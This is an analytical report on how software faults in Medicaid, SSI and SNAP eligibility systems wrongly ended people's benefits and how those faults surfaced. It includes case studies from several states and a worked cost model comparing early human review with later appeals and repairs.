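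CMS also required a stopgap until each repair was finished. For example, a state could continue renewals if staff examined every household that hadn't returned its form and renewed the eligible members by hand. It could instead suspend renewals for those households, or extend the affected people's coverage for up to 12 months.

By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had acknowledged the fault, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that day that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. Becker's *Medicaid coverage to be reinstated for 500,000 people improperly disenrolled* reported that Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated more than 100,000 people were affected. Maryland's health department suspended procedural terminations in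 August and reinstated 5,153 children, according to Maryland Matters' *Federal officials warn of inappropriate Medicaid terminations* (2023). These counts were all early and depended on states testing their own systems properly.

State officials disputed the blame. Axios' *Medicaid coverage will be restored for 500K after state reviews* (2023) reported that Medicaid directors felt blindsided. Kate McEvoy, who led their national association, said CMS hadn't made clear before renewals began that states should renew each person separately. CMS replied, in effect, that its regulations had long required this. Both accounts could be true, since a rule can be in force for years without anyone checking that the software follows it.

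CMS could get states to respond quickly because it had authority over all of them and controlled much of their money. States that broke the renewal rules risked fines and the loss of extra pandemic-era funding. CMS also offered to pay 90% of the cost of approved repairs.

### Tennessee's eligibility system

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, had no such order to speed it up. Its Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), built by Deloitte, went live statewide in May 2019. Officials considered it a vast improvement on two older systems that couldn't make decisions automatically. TEDS could often approve people overnight.

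TEDS made errors with people who had once received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. Some of them keep Medicaid under special rules. Michael Hill qualified as a "disabled adult child", a category for people who became disabled before 22 and later lost SSI because of a Social Security benefit, often one based on a parent's work record. The state isn't supposed to count that benefit as income. TEDS had put him in a category that disregards less income, so it found him over the income limit.

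The software didn't properly load the markers for three such categories. Until 2020, human review depended on each worker remembering to look for the markers in a separate set of data, and the court found that workers didn't do so consistently.

In another fault, TEDS merged DiJuana Davis's family with a different family because both had the same case number in the old system. TennCare then sent her letters to the wrong address and, when she didn't answer, ended coverage for her and her five children in August 2019. The state could not tell which families it had wrongly sorted, so it relied on them to appeal or reapply. A search for duplicate case numbers before the switch might have found families like hers.

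Davis phoned three days after losing coverage and learned what had happened. The call-centre worker wrongly told her that she could only reapply. She appealed the following week, and TennCare restored her coverage in October and backdated it. Backdated coverage can pay old bills but can't replace missed treatment, and Davis had already missed an operation. By the time she could reschedule it, she was pregnant and could not have it, and she had serious complications that it would have prevented.

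TennCare had plenty of warning from appeals. Between March 2019 and October 2022 it received 88,604 timely appeals about terminations and renewals and resolved 74,629 of them (84%, or about 1,700 a month) in the person's favour without a hearing. Not all of these were system faults. Some people had probably sent in a missing document, and a pandemic rule protected most enrollees from termination for much of the period. Still, TennCare conceded so many cases that someone should have asked what they had in common.

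The appeals process also required people to explain mistakes they couldn't see. Carlissa Caudill, who had severe lung disease, qualified for coverage automatically because she received SSI, but TEDS failed to detect this. TennCare asked her what mistake she thought it had made, then closed her first appeal because she hadn't supplied the facts it needed. An earlier form had no question about whether she received SSI. She went two months without coverage and avoided treatment she couldn't afford.

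The experiences of Caudill and others led TennCare to make a wider repair. In 2020, it began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person's SSI had stopped before relying on that information to deny coverage. Agencies can learn such lessons from appeals, but TennCare learned this one only after people had lost coverage.

Other faults went unrepaired for much longer. Federal law required each termination notice to cite the specific rule behind the decision, but TennCare's notices cited a 95-page collection of rules. Officials knew this was unlawful but left the citation unchanged for more than three years after finalising the rules, because they considered other system changes more urgent. More than 179,000 people received one of these notices.

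Restoring coverage case by case also let mistakes recur. On 1 May 2023, TennCare mistakenly sent a termination notice to Curtis Amos, who is paralysed and needs 11 hours of nursing a day. It reinstated him eight days later, made the same mistake in June, and reinstated him again. In August, a worker wrongly ended his coverage without sending a notice, and his lawyers found out by checking his online account.

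In August 2024, ruling on a class action filed in 2020, the court found that TennCare had violated federal Medicaid law, disability law and the constitutional right to due process, but rejected some of the plaintiffs' other claims. WPLN News' *A court ruling against TennCare drops while Medicaid politics shift* reports that thousands of people mistakenly lost coverage. The ruling established liability but didn't settle the remedy. In a September 2024 order, issued more than five years after TEDS went live, Crenshaw (2024), the judge in the case, said that the ruling was not a final judgment and that he would keep the case while the two sides tried mediation.

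### The asset check in Supplemental Security Income

SSI had a system fault for many years. A single recipient generally can't have more than $2,000 in countable assets. When the first of the month falls on a weekend or holiday, the Social Security Administration pays that month's benefit a few days early. Suppose a woman has $1,500 in the bank and receives $800 on the last Friday of the month. On the first, her account holds $2,300, and she appears to be over the limit only because the agency paid her early.

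The agency's policy excluded early payments, but staff had to enter the exclusion, and the software let them stop someone's benefit without entering it. Weil and Rieke report in *How an SSI eligibility system wrongfully terminated benefits* that this happened to thousands of people. Most struggled to recognise the error or appeal it successfully.

The New York Legal Assistance Group sued in August 2018. Upturn, a research group, studied design documents obtained through the lawsuit and identified places where a software change could prevent the error. The lawyers could then ask for a specific repair, and Emma Weil and Aaron Rieke, who worked at Upturn, say this shortened the timetable.

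The two sides settled in April 2020 (*Settlement Agreement*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2020). The agency agreed to install a "hard stop" in its software within six months. When a worker tries to end someone's benefit over excess assets in a month with an early payment, the software checks whether the excess is no more than that payment plus $50. If it is, and nobody has entered an exclusion, the worker must deal with the early payment before proceeding. The woman in the example is $300 over the limit, which is less than her $850 threshold, so the software would block the termination.

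The agency also agreed to train staff and to check samples of cases for two and a half years. Each sample would contain 50 cases, or 100 if more than 5,000 were eligible. By the formula above, a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of finding an error only if about 6% of the cases contain one. At an error rate of 2%, the chance is 64%. The agency drew the samples from cases where the hard stop had appeared and the worker hadn't excluded the full payment, where errors were most likely. But the samples couldn't include wrongful terminations in cases where the hard stop hadn't appeared.

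The settlement didn't require the agency to look for people it had already cut off or to restore their benefits, though they could still bring their own claims. The agency admitted no liability.

The change was also narrow. Pandemic stimulus payments weren't supposed to count against the limit for a year, but they pushed some recipients' balances above $2,000. An advocate quoted in HuffPost's *Stimulus Checks Cause Some To Lose Disability Benefits* said the agency could see only the overall balance, so staff had to investigate where the money had come from. HuffPost reported that the agency later changed its policy after pressure from advocates, and that one Philadelphia man's payments returned to normal. A search for every kind of money the asset check should ignore might have revealed both problems at once.

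### Michigan's disputed fault

Michigan has not yet agreed that a system fault exists. Marie Noon's denial in September 2025 could have been the first warning. When she phoned, state workers knew nothing about Freedom to Work, the Medicaid programme she had applied for, according to KFF Health News. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) reported in July, in *'I just wanted to give up'*, that it took months of pushback to get the denial reversed.

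Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, believes the state already had information showing that Noon was disabled. Kolosova told KFF Health News that she had been unable to get a meeting with officials to find out what went wrong. The investigation found similar problems in Texas and Tennessee, but nobody has published a count of the people affected in Michigan.

Deloitte has disputed only that there are "routine" denials, and the state only that there are "widespread or systemic" issues. A fault that affected only disabled people who work could happen every time and still be rare among all Medicaid decisions.

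The state could test this by listing applicants it had refused for excess income even though its own data showed a disability. Staff would then review a random sample of those cases, counting only half of earnings where the rules require it. Finding no wrong denials in 150 cases would be good evidence against a common fault in this group. If several cases were missing the same record as Noon's, the state would know whose cases to search next.

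### What raised the alarm, and what slowed the repair

| Fault | What brought it into the open | Time until a major response | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household renewals | Federal regulator | 5 months from the restart of terminations to the federal letter | Nearly 500,000 |
| TennCare | Appeals, then a class action | More than 5 years from launch to ruling, with partial repairs from 2020 | Thousands wrongly cut off |
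| SSI asset check | Legal aid lawyers | 20 months from lawsuit to settlement, after many years of errors | Thousands |
| Michigan Medicaid | A claimant's lawyer, then journalists | 10 months from Noon's denial to publication, with no agreed repair | Unknown |

Agency staff knew some of the relevant facts in at least two of these cases. TennCare workers were searching for missing markers by hand, and Social Security's written policy required workers to exclude early payments. A workaround like TennCare's should itself trigger an investigation, because it shows that staff expect the software to be wrong.

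Callers also gave early warnings, but call-centre staff couldn't always use them. TennCare's call centre employed about 400 contractor staff, none of whom made eligibility decisions. They were trained to suggest a new application to people who had missed the appeal deadline. This may have helped some callers, but it also made wrongful terminations look like new applications.

Appeals produced enough signals of a system fault in Tennessee, but not in SSI. SSI recipients had only 10 days to appeal if they wanted their payments to continue, until a 2023 settlement extended the period to 60 days, according to Justice in Aging's *Amin v. Kijakazi*. The settlement came from a separate lawsuit, which also concerned the agency's failure to process appeals on time. Lawyers had an advantage over individual claimants because they could compare clients' cases and demand design documents, but their lawsuits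 took years. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, even repeated tribunal rulings didn't stop the fault.

An agency may depend on a contractor to repair faults in its system. In 2010, Michigan's auditors found that the state couldn't maintain its eligibility system on its own because the contractor hadn't passed on the necessary knowledge and skills. According to KFF Health News, the original contract grew from roughly $70 million to $124.1 million, and Deloitte's latest one, worth $197.4 million, runs until 2030. The state says it can now operate the system by itself.

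Repairs also compete with other software changes. Tennessee left its unlawful notices in place for this reason, and states now have to add the new Medicaid work requirement to similar systems by January. Brooks and colleagues found that older systems were still hindering some states in 2025. A fault that affects a few hundred disabled people may rank below a change that affects everyone, even though the fault does more harm to each person.

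Divided responsibility can delay repairs further. Deloitte says that states own these systems and direct how they work, but a state may depend on Deloitte to explain what the code does. Responsibility was clearer in Tennessee, where one TennCare official had the final say over the design and updates of TEDS, but repairs to known defects were still delayed. States dealt with the 2023 renewal fault faster, partly because CMS ordered them to pause terminations and restore coverage immediately, before the dispute over who should have noticed the fault was settled.

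## Weighing early checking against later appeals and calls

The repairs described above came after people had lost benefits. Earlier review of their files might have prevented some of those losses, but reviewers would also have spent time on many correct terminations. To decide whether early review is worth paying for, an agency has to compare the cost of that time with the cost of dealing with the errors later.

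### One proposed termination

Suppose an agency's software proposes to end a household's food assistance. Having a person check the case first is worthwhile if:

p × r × (H + K + A + R) > c + d

Here p is the probability that the termination is wrong and r is the catch rate, so p × r is the chance that the check prevents a wrongful termination. The terms in brackets are the costs of that error, made up of the household's loss (H) and the expected costs of calls (K), an appeal (A) and reinstating the benefit (R). For example, if an appeal costs $600 and 5% of wrongly terminated households appeal, A is $30. On the right, c is the cost of the review and d is the cost of any delay.

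American courts make a similar comparison. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the likely value of extra safeguards against the burden on the government. But the formula can guide only decisions about optional checks. An agency can't skip a notice or hearing that the law requires, even if it costs more than it saves.

### Ten thousand proposed terminations

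All the inputs in this example are invented. An agency proposes 10,000 terminations, of which 800 are wrong. Each review takes 10 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour and causes no delay. Reviewers catch half of the errors in the cases they check. Each error prevented saves the agency $84: $24 for three 12-minute calls, $30 for a 5% chance of a $600 appeal, and $30 for 45 minutes of reprocessing. A risk score picks out 1,000 cases that contain half of the wrong terminations.

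| Cases checked | Wrong terminations | Errors prevented | Cost of review | Administrative savings | Review cost per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 800 | 400 | $66,700 | $33,600 | $167 |
| Riskiest 1,000 | 400 | 200 | $6,700 | $16,800 | $33 |
| Other 9,000 | 400 | 200 | $60,000 | $16,800 | $300 |

Checking every case costs the agency about twice what it saves, while checking only the 1,000 riskiest cases saves two and a half times what it costs. The targeted approach needs a very good risk score, which models trained on SNAP payment audits can't provide for closures.

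The answer changes if the household's loss counts. If each wrongful termination costs a household $600, preventing one is worth $684, and checking all 10,000 cases is worth $273,600. Even checking the other 9,000 cases is worth the $60,000 it costs, because preventing 200 errors among them is worth $136,800.

An agency should separately calculate the value of checking those 9,000 cases. If the household's loss were only $125, checking them would cost $60,000 and bring benefits of only $41,800. Checking all 10,000 cases would still appear worthwhile, with benefits of $83,600 and a cost of $66,700.

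Delay could also change the result. A review causes no delay if staff finish it before the benefit is due to stop. If a review delays a correct termination past the next payment date, the agency pays a benefit it doesn't owe. At $250 a month, about 830 such payments would cancel the gain from checking all 10,000 cases, assuming a $600 household loss.

The formula also leaves out correct terminations that reviewers stop by mistake. If each mistake kept an ineligible household on the programme for six months, at a cost of $1,500, about 140 of them, or only 1.5% of the 9,200 correct terminations, would cancel the gain.

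### Changing the catch rate and the appeal rate

The next table counts only administrative savings. Checking all 10,000 cases costs $66,700 in every row, and checking the riskiest 1,000 costs $6,700.

| Catch rate | Share of wrongly terminated households that appeal | Savings from checking all 10,000 | Savings from checking the riskiest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $6,700 | $3,400 |
| 50% | 1% | $24,000 | $12,000 |
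| 50% | 5% | $33,600 | $16,800 |
| 50% | 20% | $69,600 | $34,800 |
| 80% | 5% | $53,800 | $26,900 |

At a 5% appeal rate, reviewers must catch about 20% of the errors for checking even the riskiest cases to pay for itself. If a $600 household loss is also counted, checking every case pays for itself at a catch rate of about 12%. These are modest targets, but review by experienced attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals made no measurable difference to appeals or remands. An agency should therefore measure its catch rate before relying on savings from review.

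Early review saves the agency more when more people appeal, so an agency whose appeals process is hard to use has less financial reason to prevent errors, even though the people it wrongly cuts off are less likely to get their benefits back. Administrative savings alone are therefore a poor basis for deciding how much to review.

### Replacing the invented costs with published ones

The $40 hourly cost matches the figure Chohlas-Wood assumed for reviewers' wages and benefits, and he cites an average wage of $24.92 for government eligibility interviewers in 2023. The state that timed its SNAP reviews at 5 to 7.5 minutes would spend $3.33 to $5 on each. At five minutes, checking all 10,000 terminations would cost $33,300 and just pay for itself. But the five-minute reviews covered only income, and a reviewer who looks at less of the file will probably catch fewer errors.

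The closest published figure for the cost of reinstatement comes from research on churn, which in SNAP means leaving the programme and returning within four months. *Understanding the Rates, Causes, and Costs of Churning* (Mills, Vericker and colleagues, 2014) studied six states in fiscal 2011. It divided each state's certification spending among the applications and renewals the state handled, assuming that a renewal takes half as much work as a new application. When a household churns, the agency has to process an application instead of a renewal, which cost an average of $82 more. If a renewal takes only a third as much work, the average rises to $133, with a range from $40 in Florida to $231 in Virginia.

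Later publications make these estimates look firmer than they are. Digital Government Hub (2025) cites the study as showing that processing a reapplication takes twice the time and expense of a successful renewal, but that ratio was an assumption based on interviews with a few staff in one office per state. FRAC's *SNAP Churn Harms Older Adults Strains States* gives a cost of $80 to $130 per case, apparently from the same fiscal 2011 estimates.

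The interviews also suggested a much lower cost. Most staff said an application took 15 to 30 minutes longer than a renewal, or $5 to $10 in a caseworker's wages. The $82 also includes overhead, other employees' time and spending that might not fall if fewer households churned.

Mills and colleagues assumed no extra cost when a household returned within a month, because staff could treat its paperwork as a late renewal. Depending on the state, 62% to 79% of churning households returned within a month. The $82 therefore averages roughly $17 to $31 across all churning households, close to the example's $30 for reprocessing.

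The churn study doesn't give separate costs for calls or hearings, so the $24 and $600 in the example are invented. A call may well take longer than 12 minutes. The average at Missouri's centre 2 was about 22 minutes, and three calls of that length would cost $44. An agency could calculate its own figures from phone records and the hearing office's payroll, provided it counted the time staff spend preparing cases as well as hearing them.

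The benefits a household misses are only part of its loss, but they are easier to estimate. In fiscal 2011, churning households that were probably still eligible missed $2.2 million in benefits in Idaho and $108.2 million in Florida, or about $240 per household for each month missed in Idaho and $250 in Florida. At that rate, a household that returned after two weeks would have lost around $125, much less than the example's $600.

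But the churn figures exclude households that stay off benefits for more than four months. If one in six wrongly terminated households lost a year's benefits and the rest lost half a month's, the average loss would be about $600.

Households can also lose more than the benefit itself. Some people told Mills and colleagues that they discovered the problem while trying to buy groceries, and that the extra spending on food left them short of money for rent or utilities. Losing health coverage can do far more harm, as it did to DiJuana Davis, who missed an operation.

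H should include unpaid benefits as well as hardship, because the household had a legal right to the benefits. A reasonable objection is that the government keeps the money, so only the hardship should count. But leaving out the benefits would let an agency treat money it owes as a saving.

The probability that a termination is wrong may also differ greatly from the example's 8%. Unrath used SNAP and earnings records and found that more than half of new entrants leave within a year, when their first renewal is due. The large majority of cases that leave appear to have incomes low enough to qualify. Some may have been ineligible for other reasons or chosen not to renew, so these exits can't all count as wrongful terminations. Still, an agency would have good reason to start its reviews with closures for missed renewals.

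### Why agencies may spend too little on review

Suppose one department pays for reviewers, another runs the call centre and a third holds hearings. The first department pays the full $6,700 to check the riskiest cases, but the others receive much of the $16,800 in savings. None of their budgets includes the household's gain.

Review has also cost states more since October 2026, when the federal share of SNAP administrative costs fell from 50% to 25%. A state now pays $30 of every $40 spent on review, up from $20. It also pays a larger share of the cost of calls and reprocessing, so preventing errors saves it more.

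From October 2027, benefit cost sharing could make wrongful terminations profitable for some states. A state that must pay 15% of benefits will save $37.50 a month when a household receiving $250 a month leaves, even if it still qualifies. Unless the state later has to pay the missed benefits, its savings will exceed the $84 administrative cost of the error in a little over two months. Chohlas-Wood cites Temporary Assistance for Needy Families as a warning. States have long had to pay part of that programme's costs, and over time they have moved money away from it, so fewer eligible families receive cash assistance.

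States have a much stronger financial incentive to review payments than to prevent wrongful terminations. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, the review needed to bring a state's payment error rate below 6% generally cost much less than even the lowest cost-sharing bill, which is $100 million for a state that issues $2 billion in benefits.

Even where the federal government measures the quality of decisions, it may have little power to improve it. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a law review article with the same lead author as the veterans' study, describes this problem in unemployment insurance. Each quarter, the US Department of Labor audits 60 to 100 of a state's eligibility decisions and expects 75% to pass. From 2010 to 2019, states met that standard only 52% of the time. A state that falls short must write a corrective action plan, and in 2022 states submitted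 874 plans for various kinds of failure. The only harsher penalty is to withdraw all of a state's administrative funding, which the department appears never to have done.

Agencies may also overlook the work that reviewers leave behind. Checking 10,000 cases takes nearly 1,700 hours, enough to answer about 8,300 calls of 12 minutes each. If the reviewers come from the phone lines, those calls go unanswered, while preventing 400 errors would avoid only 1,200 calls. Even checking only the riskiest 1,000 cases would leave about 830 calls unanswered to avoid 600, before counting redials from people who can't get through. When queues are already long, reviewers' time is worth more than the $40 an hour they cost.

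Hiring more staff solves this problem slowly. According to Ho and colleagues, unemployment adjudicators typically train for six to eight weeks and often need much longer to become confident. After California's unemployment agency took on extra staff early in the pandemic, some tasks took two to five times as long because experienced workers were training the newcomers. In APHSA's survey, 42% of states named a hiring freeze or cut as a possible result of SNAP cost sharing, which would make it even harder to add reviewers.

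### Who may do the reviewing

Federal law also limits who can do this work. It reserves many eligibility tasks for merit staff, who are public employees selected for their ability and protected from political pressure. Congress introduced this requirement for unemployment insurance in 1939, after reports that politically appointed staff were contributing to long payment delays. A similar rule has applied to SNAP since 1977. Under current SNAP regulations, only merit staff may conduct certification interviews or certify applicants.

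The Department of Labor's 2021 guidance on unemployment insurance also allows only merit staff to analyze the facts used to decide eligibility and to advise claimants about whether they qualify. A contractor's employee may enter data or record answers to set questions, but an employee who judges whether a proposed termination is correct is probably doing work reserved for merit staff.

The rules are less clear about software. Ho and colleagues argue that the 2021 guidance could rule out AI tools that analyse cases for adjudicators. Yet the department's 2012 handbook allows automated decisions on limited issues when the facts "lead to only one conclusion". An agency could read the handbook as permission to automate a simple denial and the guidance as a prohibition.

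In SNAP, a federally commissioned study concluded that a merit worker must make the final decision on every case, although Ho and colleagues note that the regulation doesn't use the words "final decision". The USDA Food and Nutrition Service added that automation doesn't reduce the number of tasks, because workers must still review the software's changes. It may reduce the time each task takes. A state that uses AI to prepare terminations for review should therefore not expect to do fewer reviews.

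Contractors can take over some phone work. Since 2020, states with federal approval have been able to use SNAP call-centre staff outside the merit system to screen people for eligibility, help with applications and answer questions about missing information. A state could give contractors those calls and move merit staff to case review. But people disputing a termination would still need to reach someone with authority over their case, which TennCare's contractor staff did not have.

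These restrictions raise the cost of review and can force a state to either miss a legal deadline or break a staffing rule. They also protect claimants, because independent civil servants should be better able to resist the pressure that led some IBM workers in Indiana to recommend early denials.

Ho and colleagues want agencies to test people and software against common standards, then use whichever combination is least likely to wrongly take a benefit away. These tests could also provide two of the numbers missing from the cost comparison: the share of terminations that are wrong and the share of those errors that reviewers catch.

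### Preventing errors without adding reviewers

An agency can also change its rules or software to propose fewer wrongful terminations. Renewal is the obvious place to start, because in the six states that Mills and colleagues studied, 66% to 90% of churning cases left SNAP at a scheduled renewal or interim report.

In another invented example, 10,000 households renew every six months, and each round wrongly ends benefits for 2% of them, which makes 400 wrongful terminations a year. With annual renewals there would be 200, and the agency would process 10,000 fewer renewals. At 15 to 30 minutes each, this would save $100,000 to $200,000 in staff time. Checking the riskiest 1,000 terminations in the earlier example also prevented 200 errors, but cost $6,700.

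Longer renewal periods allow some people to keep receiving benefits after they stop qualifying. If 500 of these households became ineligible and each stayed on for three extra months at $250 a month, the agency would pay out an extra $375,000. In SNAP, such payments can raise the payment error rate and bring a state closer to cost sharing. Requiring households to report large increases in income would reduce this cost, but some would not report them.

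Continuous coverage has had large benefits in Medicaid. According to KFF's *Medicaid Enrollment Churn and Implications for Continuous Coverage Policies*, 10% of enrollees with full benefits had a gap in coverage of less than a year in 2018 data. Chicago Booth's *How to Preserve Healthcare Coverage for Millions* reports an estimate that the pandemic pause on terminations prevented nearly 3 million people a year from losing coverage. That estimate doesn't measure how many wrongful terminations the pause prevented, because the pause also protected people who no longer qualified.

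Some interruptions in benefits are legitimate. As Mills (2015) told the House Agriculture Committee, a temporary rise in earnings can make a family briefly ineligible. But MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, warns in *An Updated Look at Rates of Churn and Continuous Coverage in Medicaid* (2021) that churn can also indicate administrative barriers for people who still qualify. An agency could distinguish the two by checking whether returning households had qualified throughout the gap.

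Simpler rules can reduce the number of facts an agency needs to get right. USDA's summary of the churn study suggests giving households more time to report changes, requiring them to report only larger ones and making monthly benefits less sensitive to changes, but benefits would then follow household needs less closely. The study didn't test these proposals, and USDA warns that they could have unintended consequences.

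Better data can prevent errors before a reviewer gets involved. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* describes a browser extension the organisation built for Washington, D.C., to flag inconsistent addresses. It also recommends software that links duplicate records for the same person. Code for America offers states help with this work and doesn't say how many errors either tool prevented. Linking records also risks merging two families through a false match, as happened to DiJuana Davis.

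Repairing a system fault may be the cheapest option. Suppose the agency proposes 10,000 terminations every month, and one faulty rule causes 300 of the 800 wrongful ones. A $50,000 repair would prevent 3,600 errors in its first year, at about $14 per error. Preventing an error would cost $33 by reviewing the riskiest cases and $167 by reviewing every case.

But someone has to find the faulty rule first, and that may be a reviewer. The cost formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the correction of the case under review. An agency can gain much more if it records why reviewers stopped a termination and gives programmers time to fix the cause. In APHSA's survey, however, 37% of states had paused other system improvements to focus on payment accuracy. If those improvements included fixes to faulty rules, the states may have postponed the cheapest way to prevent errors.
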